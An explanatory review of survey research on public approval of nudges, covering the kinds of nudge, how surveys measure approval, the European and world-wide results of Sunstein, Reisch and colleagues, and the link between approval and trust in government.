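# When people approve of nudges: the survey evidence and what it implies for AI

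## What a nudge is and how surveys measure approval

A nudge steers people's choices while leaving every option open and easy to choose. For example, a canteen manager might put fruit at eye level and move the chocolate behind the counter, where customers can still ask for it and buy it at the same price. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, quote the book's definition of a nudge as any aspect of the "choice architecture" (the way the options are laid out) that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives".

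Governments adopted the idea quickly. Britain created a Behavioural Insights Team in 2010, the United States created its own team in 2014, and President Obama endorsed the approach in a 2015 executive order. Since about 2012, researchers have asked people in more than a dozen countries whether they approve of nudges.

The definition excludes most of what governments do, including taxes, fines, subsidies and prison sentences, because these change behaviour by changing incentives. Respondents seem to care about this distinction. In *Do People Like Nudges?*, Sunstein asked 309 people recruited online about a plan that would put 3 percent of pay into savings. He found that 69 percent approved if people could opt out, but only 19 percent approved if they couldn't.

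### The main kinds

A *default rule* sets the outcome that applies if a person does nothing, with the right to opt out. For example, an employer may automatically enrol new staff in a pension plan. *Active choice* removes the default and requires an answer, as when a state makes people who apply for a driving licence say whether they want to be organ donors. Public approval of the two can differ greatly even when the aim is the same. In a national survey of 563 Americans, Sunstein found that 70 percent approved of making licence applicants answer the donor question. Jung and Mellers found that both of their American samples opposed a rule that would make applicants donors unless they opted out.

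An *automatic nudge*, such as serving food in smaller portions, works mainly through fast or unreflective processes. A *deliberative nudge*, such as a calorie label on a menu, works mainly by informing people or prompting them to reflect. Most of the papers use the terms "System 1" and "System 2" nudges, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for quick, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking.

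Researchers also sort nudges by who is supposed to benefit. A *pro-self* nudge is meant to help the person who receives it, such as a text message warning a cardholder that she is close to her spending limit. A *pro-social* nudge is meant to help others, such as a prompt at the supermarket till to give to charity.

Two nudges can share one of these labels and differ on another. Automatic pension enrolment and an automatic carbon charge on a plane ticket are both default rules that rely on people not bothering to opt out, but the first is meant to benefit the saver and the second is meant to benefit everybody. If a survey finds that people like the pension rule and dislike the carbon charge, the mechanism can't explain the difference.

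### The objection that prompted the surveys

Critics of nudging think an influence can wrong a person even if it leaves every option open. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine sets out the argument that nudges bypass people's capacity to reason by exploiting their mental shortcuts and biases, and that a government that relies on them treats citizens as "things to be manipulated, not agents to be addressed". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Sunstein quotes, worried about dignity. People invest self-respect in their own choices, including the foolish ones, and he asked what becomes of that self-respect when someone else arranges so many of those choices for their own good. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer describes a version of the objection in which being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well, and so her ability to guide herself.

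Defenders answer that officials can nudge openly and that voters can endorse a programme of nudges. They add that nobody can avoid such influences altogether, since a canteen has to arrange its food in some way.

*Decisional enhancement and autonomy* (Felsen, Castelo and Reiner, 2013) made the dispute testable. The researchers list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for an autonomous decision. The decision must fit the person's considered, higher-order desires, be made rationally with enough time and information, and be free of covert outside influence. A covert nudge fails the third condition but may help meet the first. For example, if something dulls a dieter's hunger without her noticing, she can more easily eat the way she wants to. So the theory alone doesn't predict whether the public will approve of covert nudges. The answer also matters for policy, because some studies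 suggested that covert influences change behaviour more than overt ones. Policymakers would have an easy decision if people also found covert influences more acceptable, but would have to trade better outcomes against autonomy if people found them less acceptable.

### How the surveys ask

The simplest design is a yes-or-no question about a hypothetical policy. Reisch and Sunstein (2016) used it in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, surveying about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 1,000 in each of five other countries. Respondents saw fifteen policies, one per screen, each under the question "Do you approve or disapprove of the following hypothetical policy?" Those were the only two answers available, and "approve" was always listed first. The descriptions were deliberately sparse and did not say which party or leader was behind the policy or how it came about.

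If the sample matches the population, this design measures the share of the public that would say yes, and because the items are the same everywhere, researchers can compare countries. But the design doesn't show how strongly people feel. Sixty percent approval could mean that most people mildly approve while a minority strongly objects, or the reverse. People who have never thought about carbon offsets must also pick a side, and their answers count as much as anyone else's. Each item also combines several elements. For example, a rule that makes electricity companies enrol customers in green energy by default combines an aim, a tool and a legal mandate on business, so a person who disapproves could be rejecting any of them. Sunstein concedes that the green energy question in his American survey gave no information about costs or benefits.

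Rating scales recover some of the missing intensity. Jung and Mellers first let people answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". Those who said yes then rated their support from 0 to 3, those who said no rated their opposition from 0 to −3, and a "maybe" counted as 0. In the first of their two studies, 250 people judged thirteen nudges this way and then rated each one on six further points, such as how far it threatened autonomy and how well it would help people decide. These extra ratings let the researchers look for reasons behind the support, but giving 78 of them demands a lot of attention from each person. An average near zero on the support scale is also hard to interpret, because it can come from general indifference, from two camps that cancel out, or from many people who wanted more detail.

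The bundling problem is harder to fix. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making*, a study of 684 members of a Dutch financial regulator's consumer panel, includes one attempt to fix it. For each of seven interventions, participants rated a specific financial use on a five-point scale from "very bad idea" to "very good idea". They then rated the tool in general, after a reminder that its sponsor could use it for different purposes. The two ratings were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.65 and 0.77. People's view of a tool may carry over from one use to the next, but it is just as possible that participants were still thinking of the example they had just read.

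Neither kind of question can establish why one nudge gets more approval than another, because any two real policies differ in many ways at once. To find out, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns participants to read different descriptions. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a gap in their answers comes from the difference between the texts. The 32 earlier studies that the Dutch researchers found range from plain surveys to experiments of this sort. Their own study was partly an experiment, in which half the participants read that policymakers were behind the interventions, half read that financial companies were, and nothing else changed.

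Felsen and colleagues tried to isolate one feature of nudges, whether they work consciously. They wrote five pairs of short scenarios and gave each of their 2,775 respondents one scenario. In the eating scenario, one group read about a cafeteria that made unhealthy food less convenient to reach, which would produce a "subconsciously-driven bias" towards healthy choices. The other group read about a cafeteria that displayed the nutritional content of all its food, so that the healthy choice would come from conscious deliberation. Both texts said that people could still pick whatever they liked and that studies had shown the policy worked.

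This is a stronger design than a list of policies, but it doesn't fully isolate how the influence works, because the two cafeterias also differ in what the management did. Someone who prefers labels to rearranged shelves may simply like information and not mind subconscious influence at all. Respondents also rated, on a nine-point scale, whether the programme would make them favour an employer (or, in the shopping scenario, a credit card company) that offered it over one that did not, which is different from approving of the programme. The sample was a young group of online workers, 29.8 years old on average, who earned 25 cents each. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make the sample representative of the public.

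Wording affects all of these designs. In an example Sunstein gives from outside the nudge debate, most people say the government should not value young lives above old ones, but when asked to choose between saving seventy children under five and seventy-five people over eighty, most choose the children. He adds that it would be "child's play" to word questions about nudges to get the answer one wants.

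### Why the sorting is a judgement

Claims such as "people prefer deliberative nudges" depend on how researchers decide which nudges are deliberative. Road markings that narrow to give drivers the illusion of speeding up are clearly automatic, and a table of projected pension income is clearly deliberative. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is much harder to classify, because it both informs smokers about a real risk and frightens them. Sunstein (2016), in *People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)*, classifies graphic warnings and default rules as automatic, and statistics and factual disclosure as deliberative. Jung and Mellers also classify graphic cigarette warnings as automatic, because people may process a lurid warning automatically even though it carries information. Both classifications are defensible, but counting the warnings as information would move a policy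 that 74 percent of Americans approved of in Sunstein's survey from the automatic group to the deliberative one, which would change the gap in approval between the groups.

The same doubt applies to other items on the Jung and Mellers list. They class a one-click request for a charitable donation at checkout as automatic, though the shopper has to answer a question, and a spending alert as deliberative, though it may work by startling the cardholder. Reisch and Sunstein group the organ-donor question, which is an active choice, with the default rules, while noting that active choice is not a default rule. Their average for that group therefore mixes the two.

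Ordinary respondents don't reliably share the researchers' categories either. Felsen and colleagues explicitly told one group that the influence was subconscious, yet 50 percent of that group rated it as more conscious than subconscious. In the group that read about conscious influence, 17 percent rated it as more subconscious than conscious. For their main test, the researchers dropped everyone who disagreed with the description. This makes the categories cleaner, but the two groups are no longer random halves of the sample. They include only people who accepted what they read, who may differ from the rest in other ways.

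Whether a nudge seems pro-self or pro-social also depends on how it is described. In their second study, Jung and Mellers described the same nudges to some people by their personal costs or benefits and to others by their costs or benefits to society.

### Approval, effect and permission

Whether people approve of a nudge, whether it changes what they do, and whether it is permissible to use are separate questions that call for different evidence. A high approval figure does not by itself show that a nudge is good.

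Researchers have to observe behaviour to learn whether a nudge works. Cadario and Chandon (2020), in *Which healthy eating nudges work best?*, pooled field experiments and found a typical effect of d = 0.12, a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation in the average result. They estimate that the best design could reach 0.74, with half of the improvement coming from targeting what people do directly instead of what they think. In a survey of attitudes to healthy-eating nudges, Cadario and Chandon (2019), in *Viewpoint*, found that acceptance fell as effectiveness rose, and that only 43 percent approved of the most effective intervention, smaller portions and packages. Yet respondents approved more of nudges they *believed* to be effective. The two results are consistent if people are often wrong about which nudges work, and Cadario and Chandon advise governments and companies to correct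 such misconceptions.

Surveys of approval don't measure whether a nudge is permissible. In Sunstein's American survey, 58 percent approved of automatically changing a woman's surname to her husband's on marriage unless she opted out. Men and women approved at the same rate. Sunstein thinks such a law would almost certainly be unconstitutional, as sex discrimination. Reisch and Sunstein point out that people may also reject a nudge because it "sounds bad", even when it would do far more good than harm and offend no moral principle. Officials will pay attention to the figures regardless, and may treat majority support as permission to act. Whether it gives them any moral permission is a question for ethical argument.

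## Six European countries in 2015 and the nudges majorities accept

Reisch and Sunstein took most of the questions in their European survey from Sunstein's earlier US survey. In the US survey, majorities approved of 22 of the 34 hypothetical nudges and rejected the other 12.

The most popular nudges gave people information. Calorie labels in chain restaurants had 87 percent approval, labels on genetically modified food 86 percent, and a graphic campaign against texting while driving 85 percent. Some default rules were nearly as popular. Eighty percent approved of the government encouraging employers to enrol staff in a pension automatically, and 71 percent approved of requiring large employers to do so. The five least popular of the approved nudges, which included automatic voter registration and a rule that lists the sitting politician first on every ballot, had between 52 and 54 percent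 approval. Their lead over 50 percent is within the survey's margin of error of 4.1 points, so a repeat survey could have found that any of them lacked majority approval.

Seven of the twelve rejected nudges were default rules. Only 21 percent approved of a census that assumes people are Christian unless they say otherwise, and 26 percent approved of registering voters as Democrats unless they ask for something else. Even among Democrats, only 32 percent approved of that registration rule. A default giving husbands their wives' surname got 24 percent approval. The other four defaults took money from people unless they opted out: $50 on the tax return for the Red Cross (27 percent) or for a made-up animal charity (26 percent), $20 a month from state employees' pay for the charity United Way (24 percent), and about $10 on a plane ticket to offset carbon emissions (36 percent).

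The other five were messages and labels. Americans rejected a new president's campaign to convince people that criticising him is unpatriotic (23 percent approval), a campaign urging mothers of young children to stay at home (33 percent), subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating (41 percent), a campaign telling people that they can change their gender (41 percent), and a label for goods made "under Communism" (44 percent).

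The totals of 22 and 12 depend on what Sunstein chose to ask. He deliberately wrote the Democratic and Christian defaults to offend people, and a list with fewer such items would have produced fewer rejections. It's more useful to look at which items failed, especially in pairs that are nearly identical.

In one pair, only the direction of the default changes. As the previous section reported, 58 percent approved of giving wives their husbands' surname by default, but only 24 percent approved of the reverse. People who objected to defaults as such would have rejected both. In another pair, the cause stays the same and the tool changes. A government campaign encouraging people to give to the animal charity won 52 percent approval, twice the figure for taking the donation by default. (The default question has a slip as Sunstein prints it, because it lets people opt out by saying that they *do*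 want to donate. The correctly worded Red Cross question got almost the same answer, so the slip probably made little difference.)

Sunstein drew two main principles from these results. People reject nudges whose goals they consider illegitimate, such as favouring one religion or party, and they reject nudges that they think go against the interests or values of most of the people affected. He explained the surname results with the second principle, reasoning that the first default matches what most couples want and the other doesn't. He added a third principle, that people must actively consent before they suffer certain losses. His narrower version of it is that most people reject automatic enrolment in charitable giving, at least when a public institution runs it.

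He also considered a principle against manipulation but couldn't find general support for it. To test it, he had written an obesity campaign in which overweight adults describe their regrets and one likens obesity to "a terrible curse". He expected people to reject the campaign as manipulative, but 57 percent approved. Sunstein (2019), in *Which Nudges Do People Like?*, explains the same results with the first two principles alone.

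### The European results

Reisch and Sunstein kept thirteen of the American items and added two that European politicians had recently debated: supermarket checkouts without sweets, and one meat-free day a week in public canteens. They acknowledge that the meat-free day is more than a nudge, since it takes meat off the menu.

The market research company GfK surveyed 7,079 people in the first two weeks of September 2015. It drew them from online panels and used quotas to match each sample to the country's mix of ages, genders and regions. Everywhere except Hungary, the questions about nudges were part of an omnibus survey, in which several clients share one questionnaire. British respondents also answered questions about their saving and spending, French respondents about Ukraine, and Danish respondents about soft drinks, hearing aids and crossing the Great Belt Bridge. The researchers concede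 that earlier questions may have influenced the answers about nudges.

The table gives the percentage who approved of each policy. The "mean" column is a simple average of the six European countries, and the last column adds Sunstein's American figures.

| Policy | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark | Mean | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign: childhood obesity | 89 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 82 | 82 | 86.7 | 82 |
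| Campaign: distracted driving | 87 | 88 | 86 | 82 | 76 | 81 | 83.3 | 85 |
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 79.5 | 87 |
| Warning labels on very salty food | 83 | 88 | 90 | 73 | 69 | 69 | 78.7 | 73 |
| Traffic-light food labels | 77 | 86 | 74 | 79 | 62 | 52 | 71.7 | 64 |
| Healthy food in prominent places | 78 | 74 | 85 | 63 | 59 | 48 | 67.8 | 56 |
| Green energy by default, encouraged | 76 | 65 | 61 | 69 | 72 | 63 | 67.7 | 72 |
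| Green energy by default, required | 74 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 55 | 63.8 | 67 |
| Checkouts without sweets | 54 | 82 | 75 | 69 | 44 | 57 | 63.5 | – |
| Organ-donor question for drivers | 72 | 71 | 62 | 49 | 54 | 62 | 61.7 | 70 |
| Cinema education messages | 77 | 67 | 66 | 63 | 40 | 35 | 58.0 | 53 |
| Weekly meat-free day in canteens | 72 | 52 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 30 | 52.8 | – |
| Subliminal cinema advertisements | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 41.2 | 41 |
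| Carbon charge by default | 40 | 46 | 34 | 43 | 18 | 35 | 36.0 | 36 |
| Red Cross donation by default | 48 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 37 | 14 | 29.3 | 27 |

Reisch and Sunstein conclude that Europeans broadly support twelve of the policies and broadly oppose the last three. The table mostly supports this. Seven of the twelve won a majority in every country, and nearly all the exceptions among the other five come from Denmark and Hungary, where approval was generally lower. In Hungary this is perhaps because people distrust their government, but the reason in Denmark is less clear. Opposition to the last three policies was less uniform than the summary suggests. Subliminal advertising won a majority in Italy, and 48 percent of Italians approved of the Red Cross default, although the paper says that "substantial majorities" rejected that default in all six countries.

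The researchers also sorted the policies into five groups, which they describe as increasingly intrusive, and averaged approval within each:

| Group | Policies | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Government campaigns | childhood obesity, distracted driving, cinema messages | 76.9% |
| Mandated information | calorie, salt and traffic-light labels | 78.0% |
| Default rules | green energy (two versions), carbon charge, Red Cross, food placement, organ-donor question | 54.8% |
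| Manipulation | subliminal cinema advertisements | 42.5% |
| Other mandates | sweet-free checkouts, meat-free days | 59.6% |

Approval doesn't fall steadily as nudges become more intrusive. Forcing companies to print labels was as popular as a government campaign, and the last group of nudges was more popular than either of the two groups before it. Reisch and Sunstein infer that people care more about a nudge's purpose than about how intrusive it is.

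That may be right, but the policies within each group vary too much to show it. Two of the three government campaigns are the most popular policies in the survey, but support for the third, the cinema messages, is 29 points lower than for the childhood obesity campaign. All three openly try to persuade people, so the method can't explain the difference. The obesity campaign offers parents information about their children's food, while the cinema messages lecture adults who have paid to see a film. The cinema rule also forces a private business to carry the message.

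### An open message and a hidden one

The cinema messages also have a close match in the subliminal advertisements. In both items, the government requires cinemas to show something "designed to discourage people from smoking and overeating". One is a public education message, and the other is an advertisement that respondents are told goes by so quickly that people aren't consciously aware of it. The goal, place and sender are the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the hidden method.

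On average, 58 percent of Europeans approved of the open messages and 41 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 26 points in France, 23 in Italy, 21 in Germany, 18 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Denmark. In Hungary, it was only 3 points, which could easily be chance. In the American survey, it was 12 points.

The 59 percent disapproval of subliminal advertising does not by itself show that most Europeans reject manipulation, because 42 percent also disapproved of the open messages. If nearly all of those people also rejected the hidden version, about seven in ten of its opponents would have disapproved even without the concealment. In Denmark, 65 percent rejected the open messages, so the 75 percent disapproval of subliminal advertising there mostly reflects objections other than concealment, perhaps a dislike of being told how to behave at the cinema.

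The 17-point gap could overstate or understate how much people mind concealment. The wording changes along with the method. "Public education" sounds respectable, "advertisement" less so, and "subliminal" has a bad reputation of its own. People may also disagree about whether flashed images work. The gap is also a net figure, so if some respondents preferred the hidden version because it would disturb them less, more than 17 percent must have preferred the open one.

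Another result supports the view that some people object to the method itself. Reisch and Sunstein compared voters of different parties, controlling for country, age and gender. Green voters' approval of subliminal advertising was about 20 points lower than conservative voters'. The two groups barely differed on government campaigns and mandated labels, which are mostly about health, so Green voters don't seem to be less interested in health.

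Even so, about four in ten Europeans accepted a technique that the researchers treat as a defining case of manipulation, after being told that nobody would notice it. People support a nudge somewhat less when its method is hidden, but many still accept it.

### How much of the problem is the default

Two of the six default-rule items, the carbon charge and the Red Cross donation, take a stated sum of money from people who do nothing. No other item on the questionnaire has a price, so the average of 54.8 percent for default rules may not show that people are wary of defaults in general.

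Without those two items, the group's average rises to about 65.8 percent. This figure pools all respondents, as Reisch and Sunstein do, so the United Kingdom counts double because of its larger sample. Weighting the countries equally gives 65.3 percent. The group was originally 23 points behind mandated information, and removing the two items closes almost half of that gap.

Of the four remaining items, only the two versions of automatic green energy are defaults. The organ-donor question and moving healthy food to a prominent shelf set no default. Approval averages about 66 percent for the two green energy defaults, about 33 percent for the two defaults that cost money, and about 49 percent for all four defaults together. A researcher could therefore change how many of the defaults on the list cost money and report that Europeans like defaults, dislike them or are evenly divided.

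The two green energy items also show that compulsion isn't people's main objection, at least when it falls on companies. Average approval is 68 percent when the government encourages electricity providers to enrol customers automatically, and 64 percent when it requires large providers to do so.

Approval of the green energy defaults is still 12 points lower than approval of mandated information. Some of that gap may reflect a dislike of defaults, but the topic could also explain it, since the information items are all about food and the defaults are about electricity. The American pension results suggest that a default can be as popular as a label. Automatic enrolment reduces people's take-home pay, yet 80 percent approved of encouraging it, presumably because the money remains theirs.

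*Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* (Lemken, Wahnschafft and Eggers, 2023) describes defaults as the least acceptable kind of nudge, though still more acceptable than policies that restrict choice. Averages like Reisch and Sunstein's can't show whether that is true in general. A fair test would compare a default with another nudge that has the same aim and costs people the same amount.

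### Taking money without asking

Reisch and Sunstein think the two defaults that cost people money failed because they break the widely shared moral rule that the government shouldn't take people's money without their explicit consent, even for a good cause. On this view, a default that relies on inattention to take people's money is unfair. Reisch and Sunstein also see a connection with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain.

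The researchers also list limits to the rule. People seem happy for a default to move money from their present to their future selves, as with pensions, and they wouldn't complain if a thief had to return stolen money without agreeing to it. The researchers don't mean the rule as an attack on taxation. They believe it extends to body parts and suspect it also covers other property and people's time, though they didn't test this.

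The evidence for a rule like this is fairly strong. All four American defaults that took money for a cause failed to win majority approval, as did both European ones, and the cause made little difference. Sunstein expected the Red Cross to do better than an animal charity, but it didn't. Respondents to the United Way question were told to assume that at least 60 percent of state employees wanted to give the money, yet only 24 percent approved. Half of Americans accepted a government campaign for the animal charity, but only a quarter accepted taking the donation by default.

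It is less clear that consent is what matters. Neither survey tested a tax form that simply asked people whether they wanted to donate. If a large majority had approved of that version, the missing consent would be the obvious explanation, but if it had also done badly, people might just dislike charity appeals on tax forms. Lemken and colleagues made a similar comparison with a donation sticker for regional milk products. In the original version, shoppers had to object if they didn't want to donate, and in the altered version, someone asked them. According to FoodNavigator's *Big Brother is nudging you* (2024), the change didn't make people more accepting. This is a small case in a different setting, but it goes against the idea that asking first removes the objection.

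Another possibility is that people react to seeing a price. Green energy can also cost more than ordinary energy, and Sunstein expects more people to opt out when they have to pay extra. If the question had added €50 a year to the electricity bill, approval of the green energy default might have fallen too, and the difference between acceptable and unacceptable defaults would look more like one between free and costly defaults.

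The rule may also vary between countries. Sunstein reports a survey by William Hagman and colleagues that asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States about automatically adding a climate fee to air fares. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted it, but more than 60 percent of the Swedes did. The question explained what the money was for and named no amount, which may have raised support. But the wording can't explain the difference between the two countries, since both read about the same policy. Swedes don't reliably support nudges, as Almqvist and Andersson (2024) report in *Low support for nudging among Swedes in a population-representative sample*.

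### Prediction or description

Reisch and Sunstein explain the overall pattern by suggesting that people approve of a nudge when they think its goal is legitimate and that it fits the interests or values of most people. This sounds plausible and fits most of the table, but that doesn't show it can predict whether people would approve of a new nudge.

The researchers never asked respondents whether they thought a goal was legitimate or whether a nudge suited most people. They inferred those beliefs from the approval figures, taking approval as a sign that people accepted the goal and disapproval as a sign that they didn't. Without a separate measure of these beliefs, it is hard to see which result could prove the explanation wrong.

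Sunstein did make some predictions in advance, with mixed results. He expected people to reject the Democratic and Christian defaults, and they did. He also expected them to reject the rule that lists sitting politicians first on the ballot, since it tilts elections in their favour, but 53 percent approved. He suggests afterwards that people may have thought the rule would make ballots clearer, or may not have noticed the bias. Either could be true. But he would have counted rejection as support for the first principle, and he could explain approval by saying that people hadn't seen the illegitimate goal, so neither result would have counted against the principle.

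Two other results go against the explanation more directly. The United Way question is the only one where respondents were told how many of the people affected wanted the outcome, and a clear majority did. By the second principle, the nudge should have done reasonably well, but it was one of the least popular on the list. Sunstein can reply that 40 percent is a large group to inconvenience, and he says that people may prefer active choice when a sizeable minority would lose out, but then "most people" isn't the right test. The cinema pair is a second exception, because both items have the same goal and affect the same people, yet approval differs by 17 points.

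A policy's goal also can't explain why people resist compulsion. In the online survey that found little support for compulsory saving, Sunstein also asked about sex education and about teaching intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Approval of sex education was 77 percent with an opt-out and 43 percent without one, and approval of teaching intelligent design fell from 56 to 24 percent when the opt-out was removed.

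A separate principle explains each of these exceptions: consent for the money, manipulation for the subliminal advertisements, and freedom of choice for the mandates. The principles are reasonable, and people may hold them, but Sunstein and Reisch arrived at most of them after seeing the answers. Each added principle makes the theory fit the answers better but also makes it harder to test.

The content of the nudge does predict the answers well. Across the thirteen shared items, the correlation between Sunstein's American figures and the European averages is about 0.95, and the two figures are on the same side of 50 percent for every item. Someone who knew only the American results could have guessed the European averages quite closely. This shows that people in these countries respond to the same features of the policies, but it doesn't show which features those are.

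Researchers could test this explanation by asking one group of people to rate the goals of some new policies and how well each policy suits most people, then asking a different group whether they approve. The explanation would pass if the first group's ratings predicted the second group's approval, and fail if they didn't. Varying the stated share of people who want the outcome, which the United Way question fixed at 60 percent, would test the second principle more directly.

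Researchers running such a study would also have to decide whose interests they mean. Sunstein admits that his results don't show whether people reject nudges that conflict with their own interests and values or with those of most people. He cites an experiment by James Cornwell and David Krantz, who found that support for a policy falls when the text says it is aimed at "you" instead of "people in general". He notes that his own questions were implicitly about people in general.

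## Differences between countries and trust in government

The European and American answers are very similar, but the seven countries are also similar, since all hold competitive elections and most are rich. To see whether people elsewhere answer the same way, Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (*A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, 2017) put the fifteen European questions to people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. They wanted a mix of political systems, cultures and income levels, but left out India because it has many languages and too few people there had internet access for an online survey.

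The market research company Qualtrics surveyed 7,927 people, about 1,000 in each country, between 22 November and 28 December 2016. Respondents saw the policies in random order and, as in Europe, could only approve or disapprove. The researchers adjusted the amounts to local currencies and incomes, so Australians read about a default donation of 70 Australian dollars instead of 50 euros.

The researchers tentatively expected the American and European pattern to hold in most of the new countries. They also expected people in China and Russia to approve of nearly everything, either because those people feared punishment for disagreeing or because they rarely opposed their governments' policies. The researchers were right about China but wrong about Russia, where the answers looked much like those in Europe and the United States. They were also surprised by unusually low approval in Japan and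 unusually high approval in South Korea.

Majorities in all eight countries approved of the campaigns against childhood obesity and distracted driving, the three kinds of food label and the cinema education messages. Sweet-free checkouts and meat-free days won majorities everywhere except Japan. Most Russians and most Japanese disapproved of the organ-donor question, and even in China and South Korea it was less popular than most other items. The researchers couldn't explain the Russian result.

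The two defaults that cost people money, the carbon charge and the Red Cross donation, failed to win majority approval in most of the countries, as they had in Europe. But large majorities in China and South Korea approved of both, and Brazilians viewed them more favourably than people in most other countries did. So the rule that a government shouldn't take people's money without their explicit consent is less universal than the earlier surveys suggested.

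### Three groups of nations

Sunstein and colleagues combined these results with the earlier ones and proposed three groups of countries:

| Group | Typical answers | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Principled pro-nudge | Majorities approve of most nudges but reject a few, such as defaults that take money | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, UK, US and, with qualifications, Brazil, Russia and South Africa |
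| Cautiously pro-nudge | Majorities approve of many nudges, but by smaller margins | Denmark, Hungary, Japan |
| Overwhelmingly pro-nudge | Large majorities approve of nearly everything | China, South Korea |

Japan had the lowest approval of the eight countries on thirteen of the fifteen items. The exceptions were the carbon charge, which was less popular in Russia, and the Red Cross donation, which was less popular in Canada. Later surveys with the same questions added Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to the principled group and Mexico to the enthusiasts. Ireland fell between the two groups.

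The boundaries between the groups are loose, though the groups are a convenient summary. The researchers didn't predict the groups, and they set no minimum approval level for belonging to one. A simple average of the fifteen European figures gives 71 percent approval in Italy, 69 in the United Kingdom, 66 in France, 63 in Germany, 56 in Hungary and 51 in Denmark. Germany is about as far from Hungary as from Italy, but it is grouped with Italy and not with Hungary. Another researcher could reasonably have put these countries on a single scale.

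The word "principled" is also hard to defend for some countries in that group. It implies that people there apply recognisable rules, including one against manipulation, but majorities in several of these countries approved of subliminal advertising, which the researchers had expected people to reject.

Only Canada, Japan and Russia roughly followed the earlier pattern, in which most people reject subliminal advertising but a large minority accepts it. In their April 2017 draft, the researchers report very high approval in "China and South Africa" and majority support in "Australia, Brazil, and South Africa". They list South Africa twice and omit South Korea, so one mention is probably a slip for South Korea. Majorities approved of subliminal advertising in at least four of the eight countries, and probably in five.

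Sunstein and colleagues offer two explanations. People in these countries may not find subliminal advertising especially troubling, or they may think that reducing smoking and overeating is important enough to justify it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because its only subliminal item has an aim that most people share. If approval stayed high when the advertisement promoted something trivial, like a brand of soap, the first explanation would be more plausible. Either way, researchers can no longer assume that most people everywhere reject hidden influence.

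### How much depends on the country

Approval of nudges can differ more between two people in the same country than between two countries. To measure this, the researchers gave each respondent a score for each of five groups of policies. The score was the percentage of policies in the group that the person approved of. They then used a multilevel regression, which estimates the effects of personal characteristics while letting each country have its own average score.

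The model also divides the variation in scores into differences between countries and differences between people in the same country. The share between countries, called the intraclass correlation, is 0.118 for default rules. This means about 12 percent of the variation is between countries and 88 percent is between people in the same country.

The table shows this share for each group of policies, along with the estimated effects of gender, age and politics in percentage points. The age column compares people forty years apart, and the politics column compares the most conservative end of a seven-point scale with the most liberal end.

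| Policies | Men compared with women | Forty years older | Most conservative compared with most liberal | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government campaigns | +0.3 (not significant) | +1.4 | 0.0 (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Mandated information | −1.4 | +2.7 | −2.7 | 9.8% |
| Default rules | −1.7 | −2.4 | −3.2 | 11.8% |
| Subliminal advertising | −5.8 | −2.8 | +9.3 | 10.1% |
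| Other mandates | −4.0 | +7.6 | −4.6 | 11.2% |

Countries can differ widely even when differences between them account for only 10 or 12 percent of the variance in responses. Subliminal advertising is covered by a single yes-or-no question, so every respondent scores either 0 or 100, and responses vary greatly within any evenly divided country. With approval near 50 percent, a share of 10 percent implies that a typical country's approval rate is about 16 points above or below the average.

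The figure for campaigns is very low partly because of which items were in the group. The researchers moved the cinema messages from campaigns to mandated information, which left only two campaigns. Almost everyone approves of both, so approval can't differ much between countries.

Most personal characteristics had only small effects on approval. Women approved of four of the five groups of nudges slightly more than men did, with the largest gap on subliminal advertising. Older people were keener than younger people on sweet-free checkouts and meat-free days but less keen on defaults. Five more years of schooling raised approval of mandated information by about one point and lowered approval of subliminal advertising by about the same amount.

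Political views had their largest effect on approval of subliminal advertising. Conservatives approved of it more than liberals did, which matches the gap between conservative and Green voters in Europe. However, the political scale is crude, because people across the eight countries may not understand "liberal" in the same way. In Australia, for example, the Liberal Party is the main party of the centre-right, so Australians and Canadians who chose the same number may not have had the same politics.

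The effects probably also depend on the topic. The fifteen policies are nearly all about health, safety or the environment, and the researchers suspect that nudges encouraging boxing or gambling would be more popular with men. A later survey gives this some support, because approval varied with people's own habits. Smokers' approval was about 3 points lower than non-smokers' for government campaigns and 7 points lower for subliminal advertising. People who ate meat more often were less willing to accept meat-free days. Body mass index and people's rating of their own health made no clear difference to their overall approval.

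### Trust within a country

The most popular explanation for the national differences is trust in government. People may assume a policy is good if they trust their government and bad if they distrust it, without thinking much about the policy itself. Sunstein and colleagues suggested this explanation for the eight-country results but had no measure of trust.

*Trusting nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2018) used surveys of Flanders in 2017 and of Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States in early 2018, with between 966 and 1,535 people in each. Respondents judged the same fifteen policies and rated their trust in ten institutions from 1 to 7, giving a total between 10 and 70. The institutions were the armed forces, the police, the courts, the government, political parties, parliament, the civil service, universities, the European Union and the United Nations.

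People with higher trust totals approved of more policies. In a regression that controlled for country, age, gender, income, politics and many other characteristics, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.33 percentage points more approval. Rating every institution one step higher adds ten points to the total, which corresponds to about 3 percentage points more approval, or half a policy out of fifteen. The predicted gap between the lowest and highest possible totals is about 20 percentage points, or three policies.

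For an otherwise average person, the predicted probability of approving when the government encourages green energy by default rises from about 55 percent at the lowest trust score to almost 95 percent at the highest. The researchers use this example to illustrate the effect, but the 40-point gap is about twice the average across all the policies. It also compares people who rated all ten institutions at 1 with people who rated them all at 7, and few people are likely to be at either end.

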